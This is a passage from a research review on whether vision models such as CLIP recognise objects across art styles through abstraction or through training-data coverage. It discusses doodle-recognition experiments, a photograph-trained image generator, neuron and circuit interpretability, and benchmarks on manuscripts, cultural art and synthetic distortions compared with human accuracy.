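The model was right about half the time on classes it had seen as quick drawings and almost never on the rest. Random guessing among 345 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. The tested objects can't be unusually hard to recognise as quick drawings, because a model trained on quick drawings of them scored 51.5%.

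Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions caused the low accuracy. If many quick drawings are captioned with the word "doodle", a model can match images to captions partly by recognising the style, relying less on the connection between a doodled lion and other pictures of lions. They retrained the model with captions that never named the style, but accuracy on the tested classes stayed near zero. They then looked for the cause inside the network and found that it processes quick drawings differently from other images.

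The shortcut may explain some of the failure, since accuracy was higher when the training data included no quick drawings. But that accuracy was still only 4.8%, and a model that had never seen quick drawings could not have learned a shortcut about them. The larger problem seems to be that training on lions in photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches taught the model almost nothing that helped it recognise a doodled lion.

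This result is hard to explain by either abstraction or recombination, but the strict version of the coverage explanation predicts it. If Kempf and colleagues had run an ordinary test on only the 330 familiar classes, the score of 50.7% would have misleadingly suggested that the model understood doodles reasonably well. The original CLIP's scores on ImageNet-Sketch can mislead in the same way.

### Recombination in web-trained models

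These experiments may explain why CLIP still scored well after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the tests. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models recombined what they had learned from the remaining images. For example, the removal might have taken out the sketches closest to a test sketch of a dog but left photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals.

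Their own results make this plausible, since recombination worked fairly well for sketches when the training data was varied enough. But the pruned data also kept some drawings of the tested objects, and a model could have learned from those directly. To show that recombination was responsible, someone would have to remove every sketch of the tested objects, keep the other sketches, and retrain.

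No one seems to have trained a model on a LAION-scale collection that includes some art but leaves out the style or object tested. Doing so would require an accurate way of finding individual styles as well as objects. Kempf and colleagues propose extending the existing filter for renditions to separate sketches from paintings and other art. The training would also take a lot of computation. Their experiments used roughly 25,000 hours of processor time, even though their base collections had only about half a million to ten million images.

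Their largest runs used CC12M as the base collection, without such a filter. Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by only 2.9 points, from 48.3% to 51.2%. Adding sketches of the 330 classes as well gave 51.7%, so partial exposure did no harm in that mixture. Adding those sketches without the other styles lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%. Because CC12M already contains sketches and clip art, these runs cannot be used to tell how a model handles a style it has never seen.

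Studies of other combinations reach different conclusions. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* found that web-trained models of every size and design did consistently well on new pairs of objects, and concluded that CLIP learns to understand each object independently. Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP-based models on artificial data in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* and found that accuracy fell steadily as more of the test pairings were new.

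Neither study settles the question for art. A model can recognise two objects in a photograph one at a time because they usually occupy different places, but a style changes the appearance of the object itself.

### An image generator trained without paintings

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model needs to have seen much art to produce it. They trained an image generator on photographs, then taught it individual artists' styles from a few examples. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to predict the random noise added to an image. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes noise step by step, guided by a caption.

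A large collection of photographs with machine-written captions was filtered in two stages to remove art. The first stage removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch", "sculpture" or "logo". The second used CLIP to score each image's similarity to a list of art terms and removed images with high scores. This left 9.11 million images.

One of the researchers inspected 10,000 random images by hand before and after filtering. Artwork appeared in 315 of the original sample and about 71 of the filtered one. Most of the remaining art was sculpture, logos and installation art, with two or three drawings and no paintings. If the sample is representative, the full filtered set still has roughly 65,000 images containing art. Finding no paintings in the sample is compatible with up to about 2,700 in the full filtered set. The filtered set has far less art than the data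 behind Stable Diffusion 1.4, a popular generator, where Ren and colleagues estimate that about a third of the images contain artwork.

Knowledge of art could also have come from the network that processes the captions. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text network, which was trained on captioned pictures, including pictures of paintings. Ren and colleagues instead used BERT, a language model that may have learned from text that Van Gogh used thick brushstrokes but was not trained on any images.

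They then collected paintings by 17 artists, with 9 to 50 examples for each and an average of about 22. For each artist, they trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, by minimising

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(X_t, C^*, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(X_t, C, t) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(X_t, C, t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $X_t$ is a painting with noise added, $t$ is the noise level, and $\epsilon$ is the noise that the model should predict. The caption $C$ describes what the painting shows, and $C^*$ adds a phrase naming the style. The generator predicts $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ with the adapter and $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ without it.

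The first term trains the generator to reproduce the paintings when the caption names the style. The second penalises any change in the generator's predictions when the caption doesn't name the style, which helps tie the artist's style to the new phrase and leaves intact what the generator has already learned about objects. The weight $w$ was 50 in the main experiments. In a test that restyled existing images, setting $w$ to zero cut the automatic style score from 0.29 to 0.14.

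### How well the generator learned a style

Ren and colleagues judged the results with human raters and with the automatic score, which compares the style of a generated image with that of the artist's paintings. The raters saw three works by an artist and chose which of two generated images better matched their style. After discarding careless participants, the researchers had 2,242 responses from 42 people.

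When Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name, 76.2% of participants preferred the images from the photograph-trained generator. This comparison favours the photograph-trained generator because it had also been trained on examples of the artist's paintings. In a fairer comparison, Stable Diffusion had an adapter trained on the same examples, and raters found the two about equally good. For this method, training on a vast amount of other art brought little advantage.

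The advantage was large when there were fewer examples. The researchers also tried two methods, StyleAligned and StyleID, that copy the style of a single reference image without further training. The table gives automatic style scores from a comparison on five artists. Higher scores mean a closer match.

| Method | Generator trained on photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on several paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
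| StyleAligned, one reference image | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID, one reference image | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Both single-image methods worked much better with Stable Diffusion, which suggests that they rely on styles the generator has already learned. The photograph-trained generator could learn a style, but only when its weights were adjusted.

As a further check, Ren and colleagues searched for a new word that would make each generator produce Van Gogh's style, while leaving the generator itself unchanged. This worked with Stable Diffusion but failed with the photograph-trained generator, so the filtering seems to have kept Van Gogh's style out of that generator.

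They also estimated which training images had most influenced some of the outputs. For an image in the style of Picasso, the five most influential were all paintings from the adapter's examples. For images in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the most influential were photographs. The researchers suggest that photographs already contain some of the patterns that make up artistic styles. Their method only approximates influence, partly by measuring similarity, so it may have picked out photographs that resemble the output but did not influence it.

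### Producing a style and recognising objects in it

The generator recombined objects and styles. After training on ten works by the nineteenth-century painter Camille Pissarro, it could produce a picture of a motorcycle in his style. It had learned what motorcycles look like from photographs and his brushwork from paintings of other things.

But CLIP has to do the reverse. The generator gets the word "motorcycle" from the caption, so it can start with the shape it learned from photographs and change the colours and texture. A recogniser starts with the altered colours and texture and has to identify the motorcycle. Success at the first task doesn't guarantee success at the second.

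The researchers told raters to judge style and disregard content, which narrows the evidence further. An image could score well on brushwork even if the motorcycle had come out badly. The artist Alan Kenny, who let the researchers train an adapter on 11 of his works, recognised his style in the results but called their composition weak.

Most of the 17 artists were also painters, and training on photographs prepares a model to recognise paintings better than other kinds of art. The failure was on quick drawings, which have almost no colour or texture to alter. Learning to imitate Monet from 20 paintings is therefore weak evidence about whether a photograph-trained model could recognise a doodle.

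Earlier work shows that a model can even produce a painted style without training on any art. In *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, Abrahamsen and Yao (2023) trained one network to turn a photograph into brushstrokes and another to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. The program could make only a limited number of strokes, so the first network had to simplify the scene while keeping enough information for the second. The painted look came largely from the simulated brush, which the researchers had designed by hand.

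The second network learned to recover what a painting depicts, which is closer to recognition. But it learned this from its partner's paintings, so it had plenty of examples in the very style it needed to interpret.

The photograph-trained generator could be used to test recognition more directly. One could add noise to a drawing of a dog, measure how accurately the generator predicts the noise with captions such as "a dog" or "a cat", and take the caption that gives the most accurate prediction as its answer. Doing this before training any adapter would show whether the generator can recognise objects in drawings after training almost entirely on photographs. Repeating it after training an adapter would show how much a few examples of a style help.

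## What the inside of the network shows

Accuracy scores can't show how CLIP recognised a drawing of a dog. Researchers have therefore looked inside the network, to see whether it treats the drawing and a photograph of a dog alike. A concept that ignores the manner of depiction might show up there in three ways:

- A single unit of the network might respond to dogs in every kind of depiction.
- The final embeddings might coincide. An embedding is the list of numbers that CLIP produces for an image, and those of drawn dogs might be the same as those of photographed dogs.
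- The network might use the same computation to get there, with the same parts active for drawings and photographs.

The best evidence of abstraction would be that a network uses the same internal parts to recognise photographed dogs and drawn dogs. A "dog" unit that responds to both is weaker evidence, because one set of parts for photographs and another for drawings could both feed it. The embeddings of the two kinds of picture would then coincide even though the network had learned each kind separately from its own examples.

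### Neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and text

A neuron in an artificial network computes one number from its inputs, and it responds to an image when that number is high. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the images that made neurons in CLIP's late layers respond most strongly. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". For contrast, they showed that a neuron in an older network responded to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn ones.

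Neuroscientists had reported something similar in people in 2005. One brain cell, for example, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. OpenAI took the resemblance as a clue that artificial and natural vision may both use abstraction.

The coverage explanation accounts for the Spider-Man neuron just as well. The web is full of drawings of Spider-Man with his name in the caption, and training pulls these drawings towards the same text as the photographs. The neuron also responds to the written word "spider", which looks nothing like a spider, so the network must have learned that link from examples rather than by abstracting from a spider's shape. It could have learned to link drawings to photographs in the same way.

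Goh and colleagues also found that most people whom CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. Whether someone has one is partly chance, but also seems to depend on how often they appear in the data and how strongly others react to them. Every CLIP model they examined had a neuron for Donald Trump, which responded to caricatures and effigies of him in many media. This fits the coverage explanation, although seeing a subject often also gives a network more chances to learn an abstract concept of it.

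Single neurons are an unreliable guide. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP could often identify the city in photographs.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Later work looks for features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. In outline, it computes

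$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the original list, $f$ is the longer one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of $x$. The second penalises large or numerous entries in $f$, so the autoencoder learns to represent each image with a few features. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the images that activate it most.

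Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP feature that responds to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature in DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, did not respond reliably to the same pictures. Stevens, Chao and colleagues suggest that captions lead CLIP to learn concepts that hold across styles, but the two networks also trained on different images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions. Some evidence against this suggestion comes from *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), which describes classifiers trained on DINOv2's features for ImageNet photographs and reports that the features carried over to other test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

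Similar features appear in other models. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP whose own features are sparse, and the images that most activate its "dog" and "cat" features include realistic photographs, abstract logos and written words. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) reports a feature in Anthropic's language models that responds to the eyes in a face made of typed characters, to the eyes in the code for a drawing, and to prose about eyes. Pushing a "smile" feature in the negative direction made the model draw a frowning face instead of a smiling one. The paper does not investigate how the model gets from the typed characters to the feature, which is the step where the abstraction and coverage explanations differ.

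These features are ambiguous in the same way as the Spider-Man neuron, because web-trained models had plenty of opportunity to learn each kind of depiction separately. Comparing models whose training art is known is more informative.

### Feature overlap after more varied training

Kempf and colleagues made this comparison with some of the models they had trained on different mixtures of photographs and art. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on the models' embeddings. For each class, they listed the most important features in each domain and measured the share that two domains had in common. If the top ten features for photographed lions and the top ten for sketched lions had four in common, the overlap would be 40%. They did this with the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 features and averaged the results over the 15 tested classes.

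The table shows how much the overlap rose, in percentage points, compared with a model trained without the added art.

| Art added to the training data | Clip art | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Other styles | +7.1 | +4.1 |
| Other styles, and the other 330 classes in the tested style | +6.9 | +3.4 |

More varied training increased the overlap, as the abstraction explanation predicts. It is hard to tell whether the increase is large, because the published table gives only the changes, not the starting overlap. The baseline model had also seen some art, because Kempf and colleagues used models trained on the unfiltered CC12M. They chose these because the autoencoders extracted poor features from the models trained mostly on ImageNet photographs.

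Higher overlap may also mostly reflect higher accuracy. If CLIP correctly identifies more sketched lions, their embeddings have probably moved closer to that of the word "lion", which the embeddings of photographed lions are already near. The overlap therefore shows that the network ends up representing the two kinds of picture similarly, but not how it arrives at those representations.

### Quick drawings take a separate route

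The failure on quick drawings gave Kempf and colleagues a reason to look at earlier layers. The embeddings of quick drawings formed their own cluster when half the captions named the style. They mixed with those of the other images when no captions named it, but the model still failed to recognise the unseen classes.

The alignment must have been between quick drawings as a group and other images as a group. CLIP chooses its answer from the final embedding alone, so a doodled lion with the same embedding as a photographed lion would get the same label. But a doodled lion's embedding could be among those of photographs and still be closer to the pizzas than to the lions.

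Kempf and colleagues then compared how the network processes each domain, using three measures.

The measure of representations is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each domain, they averaged the network's internal description of each class and recorded how similar every class was to every other. If $K$ and $L$ are these tables of similarities for two domains, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

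where HSIC measures how closely two tables rise and fall together. CKA works much like a correlation. It is high if classes that resemble each other as photographs, such as lions and tigers, also resemble each other as doodles. Quick drawings had the lowest scores of any domain, and the gap was wider for the 15 classes that the model had never seen as quick drawings.

The researchers estimated how much switching off each neuron would change the score for the correct class. For each domain, they listed the 10% of neurons in each layer with the largest effects. They measured the overlap between two domains by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each list would have 100. If 40 were on both lists, the overlap would be 40/160, or 0.25, while two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05. Quick drawings again shared the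 fewest neurons with other domains.

The last measure compares circuits, which are the important neurons and the connections between them. For each important neuron, Kempf and colleagues kept the three strongest connections from earlier neurons. They gave every neuron a label and, in each of three rounds, replaced it with one that also described the neuron's neighbours. The similarity of two circuits ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how many labels they share, so it is high when the same neurons connect in the same way.

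| Domain | Circuit similarity to other domains, all classes | The 15 classes never seen as quick drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 0.218 | 0.211 |
| Infographics | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Paintings | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| Photographs | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Sketches | 0.273 | 0.275 |
| Clip art | 0.281 | 0.278 |

The average for the five domains other than quick drawings is 0.268. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model must share enough features and circuitry between domains to recognise new combinations of object and style. In their account, the network built a separate circuit for quick drawings, which works for the classes that appeared as quick drawings in training but can't use what the rest of the network has learned about lions.

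Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that a learned link can behave like a lookup table, working well for familiar concepts but hardly extending to new ones. They connected an image network to a language model by training only a small adapter between them, and left certain concepts out of the adapter's training data, although both models already had those concepts. In one version of the test, the combined system identified the missing concepts 3.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% when the adapter had trained on them. A much larger system did better, at 21.5% compared with 87.3%. This is only an analogy for a link between doodles and photographs, because the adapter joins pictures to words.

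The circuit evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is modest, and only one domain failed so completely. Paintings don't fit the pattern well. Their circuits are about as similar to those of other domains as photograph circuits are, yet training on other styles had not helped the earlier models recognise paintings. A few lines on a blank page may also leave many texture-sensitive neurons inactive, whatever the network has learned. If so, the separate circuits could be a result of the pictures' simplicity and not the reason for the failure. A stronger test would be to train a network to use the same circuits for doodles and photographs, then check whether it recognised doodles of new objects.

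There is some evidence of computation shared across visual styles in larger models that answer questions about images. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the input to another. They disabled many different groups of heads and estimated each head's contribution from the changes in the model's score for its answer. The heads that mattered depended more on what the image showed than on how it looked, and were similar for the same objects in photographs, sketches and clip art.

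But these heads pass information from the image to the answer after a separate image network has processed the picture. If that network had already identified a dog, the heads could process every dog the same way, even if the image network used different circuits for sketches and photographs.

### The network also keeps track of style

CLIP represents the style of a picture, which a network with an abstract concept of a dog might be expected to discard. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to particular ways of drawing, painting or photographing a subject, alongside the neurons for people and objects.

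CLIP can also name styles, though only moderately well. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions on paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The best version put the correct style first for 45.7% of the works and in its top five for 83.1%. Always answering "Baroque", the most common style, would be right about 23% of the time. Many of its mistakes were between related styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism.

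The same models were much better at matching a work to a written summary, and the best version picked the right one 82.8% of the time. The summaries mentioned style and period as well as subject, so this wasn't purely a test of content. Still, from the smallest to the largest model in one CLIP family, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% on summaries but stayed at about 35% on styles. Asperti and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to style dominate the embeddings, though they acknowledge that the three-dimensional plot they based this on may distort the original data.

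Content can also influence a model's judgement of style. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) studied newer models that combine vision and language. They cut each artwork into 16 patches, extracted recurring visual concepts from the models' internal activity, and asked six art historians on the research team to assess them. The historians rated 93 of the 128 concepts (73%) at least 3 out of 5 for coherence. Blurring the four patches most strongly associated with a style generally left the model less confident in that style than blurring random patches did, so the concepts seem to affect its answers.

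The historians often agreed with the model about which concepts were relevant, but they also noticed what the researchers call "content bias". For example, the model associated trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. It had apparently learned Romantic painters' usual subjects as well as their style.

Keeping information about style need not stop a network from recognising objects in any style. Suppose the embedding of object $o$ in style $s$ is roughly the sum of an object part and a style part:

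$$e(o,s) \approx u_o + v_s.$$

If $w_c$ is the text encoding of class $c$, that class gets the score

$$w_c \cdot e(o,s) \approx w_c \cdot u_o + w_c \cdot v_s.$$

If the style term $w_c \cdot v_s$ is the same for every class, it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. The network can then label a sketched dog as a dog and still represent that it is a sketch. A network organised like this could also recombine familiar objects and styles, because $u_o$ and $v_s$ can come from different training images.

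Style causes errors when that term favours some classes over others. The shortcut that Kempf and colleagues suspected would have this effect, because it biases a model towards the objects it has seen in that style. One could look for this bias by averaging the embeddings of many quick drawings, with every object equally represented, and checking whether the average is closer to the labels of the classes the model had seen as quick drawings than to the other labels.

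## Tests on styles that are rare or absent online

Retraining a model without certain kinds of art takes a lot of compute, and outsiders can't do it at all with the most capable models. An easier method is to test an existing model on a style that its training data is very unlikely to have contained. The coverage explanation predicts that accuracy will fall sharply on such a style, while the abstraction explanation predicts that it will be about the same as on other art.

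This comparison works only if the style is the only thing that has changed. The objects must be ones the model can recognise in photographs, because a model that doesn't know what a lute looks like will fail on a picture of one in any style. People must also be able to recognise the objects, or a low score might mean only that the pictures are unclear. If $a_M$ is a model's accuracy and $a_H$ is people's, the quantity of interest is

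$$D = \big[a_M(\text{familiar}) - a_M(\text{new})\big] - \big[a_H(\text{familiar}) - a_H(\text{new})\big],$$

where "familiar" and "new" refer to two styles showing the same objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model falls from 80% on pencil sketches to 45% on the new style, while people fall from 95% to 85%. Then $D = 35 - 10 = 25$ points. Abstraction predicts a value near zero, and coverage predicts a large one.

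To find styles new to the models, researchers have used old or local traditions that may be rare online, and images that they altered or generated for the purpose.

### Illustrations from historical manuscripts

Evron, Bar-Asher Siegal and Fire (2026) ran one of the more direct tests of an older tradition in *A Visual Classification Dataset and Model Evaluation for Historical Manuscript Illustrations*. They collected 15,000 illustrations from digitised manuscripts in the Vatican Library and sorted them into 22 categories, such as "animal", "plant", "map" and "decorated initial". They compared web-trained models, used without further training, with classifiers trained on about 10,500 of the illustrations.

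| Method | Accuracy | Average accuracy per category |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot, category name only | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| CLIP, zero-shot, "a medieval manuscript illustration of" the category | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| LLaVA, zero-shot | 71.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, zero-shot | 79.3% | 70.9% |
| CLIP's image network with a trained classifier | 85.9% | 76.9% |
| ConvNeXt, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 81.3% |

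The CLIP model here is small, and LLaVA and Qwen2-VL are older models that answer questions about images. Zero-shot CLIP is 30 points less accurate than the best fine-tuned network, which looks like the drop the coverage explanation predicts. Evron and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between web images and manuscripts.

The other rows make that reading doubtful. When the researchers kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained a classifier on its output, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 85.9%. So the image network had picked up most of the differences between the categories, and zero-shot CLIP mainly lacked a way to match them to the right words. Some of those words are obscure, and a person who had never worked with manuscripts might also struggle to tell a "decorative marginal element" from a "decorated initial". The zero-shot errors are concentrated in categories like these.

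There is also less room for improvement than there appears to be. A manuscript expert who labelled 250 of the illustrations without seeing the existing labels matched them 82.4% of the time. Qwen2-VL's 79.3% is close to that, although the expert's sample may have had a different mix of categories. The fine-tuned network scored higher than the expert, at 88.9%, presumably because it had learned how the original annotator resolved doubtful cases, such as a decorated initial containing an animal.

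The way the researchers found the illustrations may have made the zero-shot models look more accurate than they are. They used LLaVA to caption a much larger collection, searched the captions for each category, and labelled the results by hand. An illustration of a horse that LLaVA had described as furniture was therefore less likely to appear among the candidates for "animal". The researchers picked varied examples, but only from what the search returned.

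The longer prompt nearly doubled CLIP's average accuracy per category. As with the sketch prompts, this suggests the style was not new to CLIP. But a full sentence often works better than a bare category name, so the longer prompt may have helped for other reasons.

### Tests of cultural knowledge

Most other work on older or non-Western art measures something other than object recognition. *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations* (Jolivet, Terriel and Vidal-Gorène, 2026) distinguishes descriptive concepts from interpretative ones. Descriptive concepts, such as animals and buildings, are visible in the picture, while interpretative concepts, such as a biblical episode or a named saint, require the viewer to know the story. Only the descriptive concepts are relevant to whether a model can recognise objects despite the style.

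Their own results can't separate the two explanations, because they trained all of their models on illuminations. The best one used a fixed image network with a trained classifier on top, and its first suggestion was correct for 69.6% of images. Each image had around a dozen correct labels out of 2,333, which made a correct first suggestion easier. The trained classifiers did best on descriptive concepts, while a fine-tuned language model that accepts images made useful guesses about complicated scenes.

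Several recent tests are almost entirely about interpretation. In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), Ranjan, Jha and colleagues asked models about 1,600 objects from Indian history, from prehistoric terracotta to modern works. One of their six tasks was to choose an object's historical period from four options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 60.3%, and GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, scored 65.0%. In a small pilot with 84 Western objects from the Cleveland Museum of Art, GPT-4o scored 67.9%, 7.6 points higher than on the Indian objects.

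The task requires knowledge of when people made certain things, and a model could recognise a bronze elephant but fail to identify its century. This result therefore doesn't necessarily show that models see familiar traditions better. Ranjan and colleagues examined 96 of GPT-4o's errors on the Indian objects. They attributed only eight to misreading the image, and the rest to missing knowledge or a failure to compare objects across time. Of the 16 errors they examined on the dating task, three were visual.

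A gap this large would also often arise by chance, because with 100 Indian questions and 84 Western ones, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The Western objects also came from four broad eras, which may be easier to tell apart than eight periods of Indian history.

*Pothen* (2026) is a similar test with 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. Nine models had to give each object's title, culture, period, origin and creator from its image. The best model got all five right for 7.87% of objects. Wrong answers tended to follow the style that the object resembled, so the models had evidently noticed the style but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. *VaseVQA* by Ge, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tests models on Greek pottery, with 67,614 questions about 31,773 images, but it too is designed to measure expert knowledge.

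Tests on Chinese painting can measure something far from object recognition. In *HanMoVLM*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade paintings from 0 to 5, with grades for the genuine works based on auction valuations. GPT-5.1 gave the right grade 17.7% of the time, about the same as guessing among six grades, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 33.8% of the time. These scores aren't evidence that the models can't see what is in the paintings. Yang and colleagues say such models can identify mountains and rivers in Chinese paintings, which would be more relevant here, but they mention it as background and don't measure it.

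### Confounding factors in rare traditions

If models did badly on a proper object-recognition test using art from a rare tradition, the result could still have several explanations besides the style.

Old and local art often shows tools, plants and ceremonies that appear in few photographs, and a model may fail to recognise them because it never learned those objects. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only on subjects that are common both in the tradition and in photographs, such as horses, boats and hands.

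Local conventions can also make a familiar object hard to identify. Some Aboriginal Australian paintings show an animal's bones and organs inside its outline, and a single page of a medieval manuscript can hold several unrelated scenes. People who don't know the convention may also struggle to identify the object, so we need scores from people equally new to the tradition to tell whether a model has failed at something human vision does easily.

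Damage is a particular problem for rock art. On four painted panels in the Iberian Peninsula, a trained detector worked acceptably only where the paint was well preserved, and did worse where pigment had faded or the rock was uneven. Rarer traditions are often older, so wear may explain why accuracy falls with rarity. The illuminations that Jolivet and colleagues used also vary in preservation and scan quality.

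Even within a tradition that the web covers very well, accuracy can differ between collections by as much as one would expect between common and rare styles. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Scenarios*, Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2025) asked models to name the saint in Christian paintings, choosing from the ten most common figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 90.45% on one collection but at least 25 points lower on another, drawn from Wikidata, where no model exceeded 64.86%.

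Spinaci and colleagues also found 36 pairs of near-identical images across two collections. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both images the same answer only a third of the time. The researchers suspect that image size and inconsistent labels are partly responsible. If these can lower a model's score by 25 points on paintings of the Virgin Mary, we can't conclude from a 25-point drop on a rare tradition that the style caused it.

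The greatest difficulty is proving that a style is rare in the training data. Researchers can assemble a large test set of a tradition's images mostly because a museum or library has put them online, where a web crawl might also have found them. The Vatican Library's scans, for instance, are publicly available, though they may still be scarce in CLIP's training data because CLIP trains on captioned images and library scans often have no useful caption. Neither Evron and colleagues nor Ranjan and colleagues estimated how many images like those in their test sets the models had trained on, though both suggest that web data underrepresents such images.

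When a company keeps its model's training data secret, nobody outside the company can make such an estimate. In *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval* (2023), OpenAI's CLIP scored 60.3% on a collection of artworks where the best earlier method had scored 34.9%. The researchers acknowledged that CLIP might have trained on those images and that they could not check.

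There is therefore little direct evidence from rare traditions. The manuscript results are compatible with both explanations, and the studies of Indian, Greek and Chinese art mostly address another question. A convincing test would need familiar objects, a comparison with people, and a count of how often the style appears in the training data, but none of the tests above has all three.

### Distortions designed to be new

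Making new images avoids much of the uncertainty about what is online. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues altered photographs in ways they thought would almost never appear in a web crawl. They started from ImageNet-C, an older test that adds blur, noise and similar faults to ImageNet's photographs. That was a good test for networks trained on clean photographs, but the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures.

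LAION-C uses photographs from ImageNet's validation set, grouped into 16 broad classes such as "dog", "boat" and "chair". Each class has 273 photographs, and each photograph is distorted in six separate ways at five levels of intensity, for about 131,000 images in all.

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of a grid with a small unrelated photograph of a similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
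- **Vertical lines** rebuilds the image from short coloured strokes that roughly follow its edges.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with hundreds of circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** scatters small patches of other photographs over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Li and colleagues gave three arguments that these images are further from web data than ImageNet-C is. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's faults and easily found similar pictures. They showed that models do much worse on LAION-C. And they compared the collections numerically, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This passes two sets of images through a network and measures how far apart the results are:

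$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary within each. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This evidence does not prove that LAION lacks such images. The search shows only that ImageNet-C is not new. Difficulty is a poor measure of novelty, since an image can be hard to recognise because little of the object is left. The FID was computed with a CLIP model, so it measures how unusual the images are in CLIP's feature space, and a distance between whole collections could also hide a few million close matches within LAION. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres online. The vertical lines, the checkerboard and the heavy covering of stickers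 seem more likely to be new, because they would have little use outside an experiment.

### Models compared with people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the collection, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which 19 people made 11,400 judgements. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The table averages accuracy over the five levels of intensity.

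| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best single model, a very large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%. Averaging the best human score on each distortion gives 55.2%, but this isn't one person's result, because each participant saw only two of the distortions. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

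People in the experiment saw 300 images in a row with the same distortion and could get used to it, an advantage the models lacked because they process each image independently. The models still matched or beat the best people on four of the six distortions and came close on the other two.

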